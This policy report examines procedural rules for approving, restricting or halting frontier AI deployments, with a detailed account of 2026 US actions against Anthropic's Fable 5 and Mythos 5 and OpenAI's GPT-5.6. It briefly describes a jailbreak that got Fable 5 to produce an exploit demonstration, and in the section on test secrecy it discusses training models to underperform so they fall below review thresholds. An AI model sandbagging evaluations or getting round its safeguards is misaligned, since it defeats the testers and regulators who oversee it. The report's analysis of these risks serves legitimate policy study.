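# Procedural requirements for approving or halting frontier AI model deployments

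## What approval, restriction and halting mean, and what a procedure adds

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. For most of the time such models have existed, American developers decided for themselves when to release them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give a federal standards agency access to major new models before release. In 2026 the US government went further by having one launch narrowed and another model withdrawn, and members of Congress drafted bills that would write such powers into law.

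Procedural requirements are the rules an authority must follow when deciding whether to approve, restrict or halt a deployment. They set what it must publish, whom it must hear, how long it may take and who can overturn the result. How strict the safety standard should be is a separate question, because a standard of any strictness can come with an elaborate procedure or almost none.

### Three powers over a model

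Deployment means making a model available to others, while internal use means the developer's own use of it. Most proposals concern deployment. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would also have government evaluators test models before internal use.

Under pre-deployment approval, a developer may not release a model until an authority has consented, as Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require. If the authority does nothing, the model stays unreleased, whereas under a power only to block, the release would go ahead. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses the wider term "approval regulation", which also covers permission to train a model.

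Restricted release falls between approval and halting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes staged release, in which a developer gives a model to progressively larger groups so that it can find faults before everyone has access. Governments can also request a restricted release. In its announcement of GPT-5.6, quoted by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, OpenAI said it began with a limited preview for a few trusted partners at the government's request. Restricting release provides evidence about the model and some of the benefit of release, but it also determines which customers get the model first.

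A halt order is a government order to suspend, restrict or withdraw a model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports on a bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. A provisional order is a short-lived halt order that officials issue on a preliminary judgment, before a full finding or hearing.

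How much a halt order can achieve depends on where the model runs. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that turn an input into an output. If a developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, customers can only send requests to the model, and the developer can update the safety filters, revoke access or shut the system down (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026). An order to that company therefore reaches every user. If the developer has published the weights for download, the order reaches almost no one, because anyone with a copy can run it, alter it and pass it on.

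Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can partly undo an open-weight release by taking the files down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this puts a significant barrier in front of casual users, though a motivated user can still find a copy elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. It concludes that pre-release capability tests should trigger precautions earlier for open-weight models. Decisions about these models have much effect only if they are made before publication.

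Even a hosted model can be recalled only while its weights stay secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### The procedural constraints

Legislators can attach any of the following to any of the three powers, singly or together.

- Published criteria let a developer work out in advance what its model must pass, and let outsiders check whether officials treated two companies alike.
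- Notice gives a company warning of what the authority intends and on what facts, so that it has time to prepare an answer.
- A right to reply gives the people who know the model best a chance to correct a mistake before it becomes a decision.
- Written reasons oblige officials to connect their evidence to their conclusion.
- A burden of proof settles who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.
- Time limits stop an authority from blocking a model simply by never deciding, and stop a provisional order from quietly becoming permanent.
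- Publication of the decision shows other developers and the public what the authority will accept.
- Judicial review lets a court, which had no part in the decision, examine whether it was lawful and adequately reasoned.
- Notice to the legislature allows its members to watch how the executive uses the power they granted.
- A legislative vote, which in one form is the legislative veto, gives elected members the chance to approve or cancel the decision themselves.

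### General rules and orders against one company

American law sorts binding agency decisions into rules and orders, and officials have different obligations to the people affected by each. A rule typically covers a whole class and applies to future conduct. For example, a rule could bar developers from releasing any model above a stated level of cyberattack skill without stated safeguards. An order decides a particular case, and could require one company to withdraw a specific model. Stephenson (2023), in *Embedded Rules*, recalls that generations of law students learned to treat the two as mutually exclusive categories that together cover everything an agency does.

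*Informal Administrative Adjudication* (Harrington and Sheffner, 2021) describes two Denver tax cases that show why the difference matters. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had charged a tax to the residents of one district without offering them an oral hearing, and the Supreme Court held that this violated due process. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), state boards had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver, also without a hearing, and the Court found no violation. It explained that *Londoner* had involved a small number of people, "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

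This distinction is harder to apply to frontier AI because so few companies build the models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and a threshold written in general terms might apply to only one. The rule would not become an order for that reason alone. Harrington and Sheffner cite *Anaconda v. Ruckelshaus*, in which a federal appeals court did not require a trial-type hearing for an environmental regulation that applied to a single company, because many other parties had an interest in it.

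The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default duties for both kinds of decision. Congress delegates the technical detail of complex policies to agencies, and public comment is one of its controls on that power (Congressional Research Service, 2021). An agency normally makes a general rule through notice-and-comment rulemaking. It must publish a notice that gives its legal authority and the substance of the proposal, accept and consider written comments, and then issue the final text with a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. The rule normally cannot take effect until at least 30 days after the final text is published.

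The U.S. *Administrative Procedure Act* contains two exceptions that could exempt much of AI policy from its rulemaking duties. Those duties do not apply to military or foreign affairs functions, and an agency may skip notice and comment when it finds, for good cause, that they are impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts read the good-cause exception narrowly, but Mark and Scher think AI rules could plausibly qualify under either exception.

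Most of the delay in rulemaking comes from outside the Act, which sets no length for the comment period. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for the White House budget office to review a significant proposal, usually 30 to 60 days for comments, and up to 90 more for review of the final text. If each review runs its full term, the process takes seven to eight months, not counting drafting. They want Congress to exempt AI regulators from much of this. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is more moderate. According to a summary from her office (2026), it sets 180-day deadlines for three notice-and-comment rulemakings, which is somewhat faster than the usual process.

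An order against one company carries fewer fixed duties than one might expect. The U.S. Code's *Administrative Procedure Act* treats licensing as a kind of order, and licensing includes granting, suspending, limiting and withdrawing any form of permission. So under an approval statute, approving a model and later withdrawing that approval would both be orders. If the statute calls for a hearing "on the record", the company gets something close to a trial, with evidence, cross-examination, written findings and a judge somewhat independent of the agency.

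Most agency decisions in individual cases fall outside that formal model, and few default duties apply to them. Harrington and Sheffner list these duties: a party may appear with a lawyer, the agency must finish within a reasonable time, and when it denies a request it must give prompt notice and, usually, a brief statement of the grounds. The Act gives no general right to rebut the agency's evidence. The Constitution's Due Process Clause may require more where life, liberty or property is at stake, but courts may not add procedures that neither a statute nor the Constitution requires. If Congress wants to guarantee AI developers a right to reply, it has to put that right in a statute.

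The U.S. Code also requires an agency, before it withdraws a licence, to give the holder written notice of the facts and an opportunity to comply, except in cases of wilfulness or where "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". A regulator who believes a model is dangerous will usually be able to invoke the safety exception, so the protection is weakest in the cases where a halt order is most likely. On the wording, it also covers only licence holders, so a company that never needed permission to release its model is not protected. In this one respect, an approval scheme would improve that company's position.

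The Act creates a presumption that courts can review either kind of decision if it is final agency action, unless a statute precludes review or the law commits the matter to the agency's discretion. Under the U.S. Code's *Scope of review* provision, a court must set aside action that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's authority or ignores required procedure. It must also compel action that an agency has unreasonably delayed, so a developer waiting too long for approval could ask a court to order the agency to decide.

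The First Amendment might add further duties. Mark and Scher explain that a licensing scheme that restrains protected speech needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and that the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. These safeguards are not required if a court finds that the scheme regulates only the time, place and manner of speech. Whether an AI model counts as speech is unsettled, but Mark and Scher guess that the First Amendment protects the algorithms and not the weights.

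### Two kinds of error

A regulator can err by allowing a dangerous model to be deployed or by blocking a safe one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act before the science is strong risk ineffective or unnecessary regulation, while those who wait risk serious harm without adequate safeguards.

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and *C* the loss from blocking a safe one. Blocking does less damage on average when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *C*/(*C* + *H*). If *H* is 99 times *C*, officials should block at anything above a 1% chance of danger. If *H* is only four times *C*, perhaps because the model is hosted and a halt order could cut the harm short, the threshold rises to 20%. These figures are invented, and nobody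 can measure *H* or *C* with much confidence, but they show why the burden of proof matters. Requiring the government to prove that danger is more likely than not sets the threshold at 50%, which is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

Some procedures can reduce both errors. A developer's reply, for example, may show that officials misread a test and overestimated or underestimated the risk. But a thirty-day exchange keeps a safe model off the market if it has not yet been approved, and keeps a dangerous one in use if it has already been released. A provisional order avoids the second problem by halting the model before the company is heard, but it leads to more mistaken halts.

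Deadlines show even more clearly the trade-off between delaying safe models and releasing dangerous ones. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework that requires a government evaluation before release but lets the developer ship if the evaluators have not finished in time. This prevents indefinite delays for safe models, but a dangerous one can be released because the agency was short of staff. If an unfinished evaluation blocked release instead, the same shortage would hold up safe models. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern that the voluntary 30-day review in Executive Order 14409 may be too short to find the risks.

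Publishing the criteria also has both benefits and risks. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that the US government has not released its framework for reviewing models, so it is unclear which models the framework covers. A developer may needlessly hold back a harmless model as a result. Publishing the framework would prevent this, but a developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it, and a hostile state can learn what the government is looking for.

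General rules and individual orders also differ in how soon they can take effect. Hashim and colleagues report that under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. The government could therefore halt a model before most of the bill's safeguards were in force.

### Five positions

People who accept everything above still disagree about which error to fear more and whom to trust with the decision. Defenders of executive discretion want officials with access to secret intelligence to decide case by case, under criteria that stay classified where publication would help an adversary. Others see the government's power to block releases as the greater danger because it is open to favouritism and censorship. They would keep that power narrow and make the government prove its case. Supporters of approval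 before release argue that some harms cannot be undone, so an authority should first have to clear the model or license the developer. A fourth group would allow release by default but let officials halt it quickly in an emergency, under fixed rules that make the order lapse unless officials justify it. Advocates of legislative review think decisions this important need the consent of elected members, or at least a real chance for them to object.

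## How the United States government restricted frontier models in 2026

### A restricted model and a shelved order

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that would use it for defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. No law required this restriction, and the government had no formal procedure for such a model. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it worked with several government departments on a procedure from about the second half of April.

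Officials already had an informal channel for testing AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In early May 2026, CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). News had broken the day before that the White House was considering pre-clearance of new models. By 21 May, the Commerce Department had taken down its announcement that companies would share unreleased models, according to the Indian news site New Kerala (2026).

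White House staff meanwhile drafted an executive order with a 90-day review period. President Trump shelved it in May, worried that it would stifle innovation. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as White House AI czar in March, was instrumental in the delay and dropped his opposition once the period fell to 30 days. A president can issue an executive order without inviting public comment, so how long the government could examine a model was settled in private. The final order does not explain the length of the review period.

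### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It creates a category of "covered frontier models" for AI models whose cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold. Under section 3(a), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The director relies on a classified benchmarking process, and the government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies but cannot determine this itself beforehand.

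Section 3(b) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would select together. The period ends when the partners get the model, although press accounts often describe it as 30 days before public release. The text does not limit how long the partners may have the model before the public gets it.

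The order also has no rule for what happens if the testers are still working on day 30. The Brennan Center thinks the developer could then release the model over the government's objections, at the risk of legal and financial backlash. Testing could realistically run late. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three bodies responsible for the process, has lost a third of its staff under this administration, and the order relies on existing appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service.

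Officials later relied on section 3(c) when they denied running a licensing system. It provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing because it only governs how to read section 3. Section 5(a) preserves departments' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

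Under section 5(c), the order creates no right, "substantive or procedural", that anyone can enforce against the government. Presidents routinely include this clause in executive orders. If the NSA misapplies the threshold, or the government keeps testing a model for 40 days, the developer therefore cannot sue under the order and would need a claim under another law.

### The directive of 12 June

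On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped the company attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch.

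At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department uses these letters to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence for something that may not need one under the general rules. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The requirement ran "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented.

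By its terms, the letter did not restrict American users. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The licence requirement therefore had the same effect as an order to halt a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Lutnick cited laws allowing the government to control civilian technology that an adversary's military might use for intelligence, but he did not explain why these two models needed controlling. (The Harvard Law Review noted that lawyers dispute whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad.) Anthropic learned of the specific concern only by word of mouth. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify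 several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has no direct responsibility for AI testing, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond before the letter. The administration says the company did not take the concern seriously (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic said on the evening of the directive that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Both accounts could be true if officials raised the matter informally and Anthropic judged it minor. Even then, the company had no written notice of the facts and no deadline for responding.

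Six days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, which covered most of the missing procedure. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence the department had and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They asked when anyone in government first raised the problem with the developer and whether the developer had an opportunity to fix it. They also asked what criteria would end the restriction, how long that would take and who would decide.

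Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal sign-off. Oddly, a company's request to export therefore gets a wider review than the government's decision to restrict its exports. Kessler also denied that the directive rested on a phone call from Amazon. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments were CAISI's job, not his bureau's.

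Anthropic disputes that the jailbreak was dangerous. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers later examined both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, researchers at the office to which Kessler attributed the government's risk assessments thought highly of the safeguards that the directive had treated as inadequate.

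These claims come from the company that lost its product, and the government may have known more. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions anonymous reports of a fear that a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the exploit. If the government had published its reasons, outsiders could have judged whether the model it halted was dangerous. On the public evidence, the case for a complete shutdown looks weak.

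### How the restriction ended

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. In a letter on 26 June, he wrote that talks had produced "significant progress" and that Anthropic now had appropriate safeguards against diversion of the models. He let the company restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and give its own foreign employees access again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. He reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to alter the list "at any time".

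On 30 June he removed the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce. According to The Next Web, Anthropic agreed in return to find and fix security risks on its own initiative, tell the government about malicious activity, and help with standards for later models. Anthropic says it also promised government evaluators expanded early access to models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and significant computing power for their research.

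Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. By Anthropic's account, the technique was never very dangerous.

The restriction lasted 18 days, much less time than a court case or rulemaking would usually take. Anthropic presented its evidence only after the model was offline, and no independent person weighed it. The department that imposed the restriction also decided when to lift it and on what terms. Nothing in the process prevented the department from taking much longer.

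On the night of the directive, Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the directive had not met those principles. On 30 June, the day Lutnick lifted the last controls, it called for strong regulation that would apply equally to every frontier developer.

### GPT-5.6: a request before launch

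While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. An Axios source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved the model".

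According to the same source, the reason for the request was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results partly support the comparison. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that its flagship version was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws, while using about a third as much output. In tests on two web browsers, however, it found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach the critical level of cyber risk in its internal safety policy. It had still planned a phased release, citing the limits of benchmarks as a reason.

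OpenAI opened the limited preview on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. About 20 organisations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Altman told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer", as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. WIRED reported in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* that OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it. OpenAI executives said they could not share how the White House made its choices, and confirmed that the executive order's voluntary framework did not exist yet.

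OpenAI was better placed than Anthropic because it knew of the government's concerns before the launch and had continuing contact with the people testing its model. Its technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions while CAISI ran additional tests. But a company that wanted GPT-5.6 and was left off the list had no published criteria to meet, and the executive order gave it no way to object.

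There was no fixed end date either. Altman hoped for a broad release a "couple of weeks" after the preview. On the night of 7 July, OpenAI announced that the models would launch publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

OpenAI cooperated but wrote that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the users and cyber defenders who needed them. The company described its agreement as a short-term step and the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. A White House official told CNN, in a report carried by Hiru News, that the administration was continuing "to collaborate with frontier AI labs".

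### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework, which might have replaced these improvised arrangements with a known procedure. On 3 August a White House official said it was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the administration would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. Many observers had expected to read the framework because the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official said the administration was not going to "broadcast" a document to the world merely because it was unclassified (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

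The next day officials took a group of companies through the document and told them it would stay private. The order does not require publication, as Axios noted in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Judging by the order, the framework's main headings should cover how a developer finds out whether its model qualifies, how the government protects the model and the company's secrets during testing, and which trusted partners get early access. Only participating companies can see further details. Allied governments did not know whether they could count as trusted partners.

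Secrecy is a practical problem for a voluntary scheme because a company can hardly volunteer for terms it has not seen. Semafor reported industry concern that firms outside the briefing might stay out of the reviews for this reason. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the large laboratories have an advantage because they commented on the draft, while open-source developers, who cannot take a release back, were largely absent from the preview.

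Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. By September, a coalition of left-leaning and right-leaning groups was asking for the testing framework to be published. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on 10 September that the White House had still not released it.

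Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records, with exceptions. Hale (2026) covered the suit on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Within two weeks the group had 132 pages of records. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, saw the pages and wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

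The government also reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, but this did not produce the main documents. In a letter at the end of October, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key records about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Reed (2026) reported in *White House withholds AI testing framework records* that the office withheld all 30 of its records on the subject and cited national security among its grounds. That is hard to reconcile with the official's August remark, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The withheld records may also describe the classified threshold, but outsiders cannot check.

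Judicial review in this case went only as far as an outside group's lawsuit for documents. The group did not ask the judge to rule on whether officials had treated any particular model correctly.

### Voluntary review or licensing?

After Axios reported that OpenAI had received a "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official rejected the description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in a statement printed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model, and that testing and meetings with government experts were voluntary. The official cited the executive order as proof.

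Critics call the arrangement "de facto licensing", meaning that it is voluntary in name but developers cannot safely refuse it. The Center for American Progress makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one. The government forced Anthropic's models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted a narrower launch than it wanted. The center infers that OpenAI had noted what happened to Anthropic, whose separate quarrel with the Pentagon had already raised suspicions of retaliation. Critics on the right use the same label. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

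Lutnick's letter explicitly required Anthropic to get a licence before serving Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign users, under threat of criminal penalties, so the licensing was hardly just de facto. The requirement applied to models already on the market and did not formally cover Americans, so it differed from a general rule that every developer must get consent before release. Still, for 18 days Anthropic could not decide the scope of the two releases on its own.

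The White House has a better case on GPT-5.6, because OpenAI itself described a request and no official is known to have issued an order. OpenAI also may not have acted out of fear. An Axios source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so it might have agreed to a limited preview anyway. Still, Altman had told staff that the government was approving customers, and he wrote publicly that the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI may have been legally free to decide the timing and scope of the release alone, but it did not do so.

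Kessler's testimony supports the critics more strongly than anything OpenAI did. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next frontier laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that any company straying from the executive order's process now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of its models. Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, was presenting a compulsory power as the backstop to a voluntary process. A developer hearing this would reasonably conclude that declining a review could lead to a letter like the one Anthropic received.

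The dispute would be easier to settle if a developer had declined a request and launched on its own schedule, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did so in June. Anthropic complied with a legal directive, and OpenAI judged that cooperating was the quickest way to a full release.

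## The case for executive discretion and classified criteria

Someone can think the Commerce Department treated Anthropic badly in June and still want officials to have wide discretion over frontier models. Even the Center for American Progress, which objects to most of the administration's process, acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same.

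### The argument for discretion

Defenders of executive discretion point first to how good the models have become at hacking. Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* argues that a model as capable as Mythos forces a national security response from any government, even one that took office opposing AI regulation. On this view, the 30-day review lets the government start securing critical infrastructure before attackers have a comparable model. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a conference in September that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", as Starks (2026) reported in *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*. Cairncross called the race exponential, meaning that a country that falls behind will find it much harder to catch up.

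Ordinary rulemaking is too slow for decisions about frontier model deployments. A full-length rulemaking takes seven or eight months, not counting the drafting. If an agency had proposed a rule when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the final text might have come out in November or December, but the public could use both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 by mid-July.

Fixed criteria also go out of date. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed cutoff gradually misses models it was meant to catch. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government benchmark is a sturdier foundation than Biden's order if it can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous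 threshold. Officials can revise a classified benchmark as soon as they see a new kind of attack.

The government also has information it cannot share. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, expertise in cyber and weapons defence, and secure computing among the capabilities that no private company can replicate. Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts a message showing that a foreign group has found a way around a model's safeguards. If officials had to publish their evidence before restricting the model, they might have to choose between losing the source and leaving the model available.

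Cairncross argues for cooperation. He said on 1 October that once the government enters the field directly, it tends "to want to adjust the dials directly", and that this is hard to reverse. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that he thought it would slow innovation. Informal dealings can also end quickly. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, and a lawsuit over the launch could easily have taken longer.

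### Speed, cooperation and ageing rules

The need for speed is a good reason to let officials act before any rules exist, but it does not explain why they kept the rules private after writing them. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which summarises the government's October letter to Protect Democracy. Posting it online would not have delayed any review. An agency with good cause can also put an interim rule into force immediately and take comments afterwards.

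Restricting access to a model may gain officials little time. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, 38 days after Anthropic first released Fable 5 and eight days after the public launch of GPT-5.6. K3 had largely caught up with both in performance, though not necessarily in hacking, according to a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House science office, claimed that Moonshot had distilled Fable, meaning it trained its own model on Fable's outputs. If he is right, tighter restrictions on access to Fable would have slowed Moonshot down. That is an argument for restricting access quickly, but not for keeping the criteria secret.

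Cairncross's warning against direct control is a serious one, but officials were already exercising such control. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating who could use the latest models. One said that future early-access programmes would need explicit government approval of their partners. The White House denies approving releases. But according to Bot Mutiny's summary, 28 of the records that the government withheld from Protect Democracy are messages to AI laboratories, dated from 25 June to 17 September, identifying trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access". If the summary is accurate, the government began telling laboratories which customers could have early access more than three months before Cairncross's warning.

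Cooperation has also been narrow. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials presented the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the officials also told the firms they would hold a public event to promote it. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by the end of June, some people in the industry wanted Biden-style regulation back. They presumably wanted it because Biden's rules were public.

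An agency can keep published criteria current by dating each threshold and replacing it every few months. The framework avoids going out of date by being vague. People briefed on it told Axios that it defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. A developer of a closed model cannot tell from this wording whether its next release will be covered. The framework excludes open models, so it gives no extra time to deal with the risks they pose.

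### What has to stay secret

The argument for secret test items is much stronger. Suppose a test contains 200 hacking tasks, and a model must be reviewed if it solves at least 100. A model that can solve 120 should be reviewed. But if its developer learns 50 of the tasks and trains the model to fail them, the model will solve about 90 and escape review, even though its hacking skill is otherwise intact. A developer that knew only the threshold could not cheat this way, because it would not know which tasks to fail.

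Tests of safeguards have a similar weakness. Anthropic's new classifier reliably blocks the technique in Amazon's report, but this is little evidence that it would block techniques Anthropic hasn't seen. A developer that sees every attack prompt before the test can block those prompts without fixing the wider problem. Officials therefore have good reason to withhold the prompts until they finish testing, and then to give the developer enough detail to fix what they found.

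A realistic cyber test may use software flaws that the manufacturer has not yet fixed, and publishing them would immediately help attackers. Intelligence about who is trying to misuse a model needs protection for as long as its source does. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accepts secrecy for details that could help someone mount a cyberattack, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model, the meaning of "state of the art" or the evaluation criteria.

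Whether to classify the exact threshold is a harder question. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to underperform on anything resembling a cyber test, so that it scored just below the cutoff. Testers can look for this but may miss it. However, most researchers at a laboratory have no security clearance, so if the threshold is classified, they may not know whether the model they are training will need a review. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the type of threshold and keep the score and the tasks secret. For instance, officials could announce that they will review any model able to build a working attack on an up-to-date web browser without human help. A laboratory could use that description to plan, and could still ask for a written ruling in a borderline case.

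An agency can often publish test results while keeping the tests themselves secret. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, used to publish information about models' capabilities. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration put the June order into effect. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the administration about this (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If CAISI could describe its findings before June without ruining its tests, it could probably still do so afterwards, although it might have to withhold a finding that a model can exploit a flaw until the flaw is fixed.

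Knowing the rest of the procedure would probably not help an adversary. A hostile state would be no better at hacking if it knew which official decides, that the official has ten days, or that the developer has five days to reply. A standard form for the reasons would not help it either, if the form put the type of concern in a public part and the evidence in a classified part. The FRONTIER Act uses classified annexes for this purpose.

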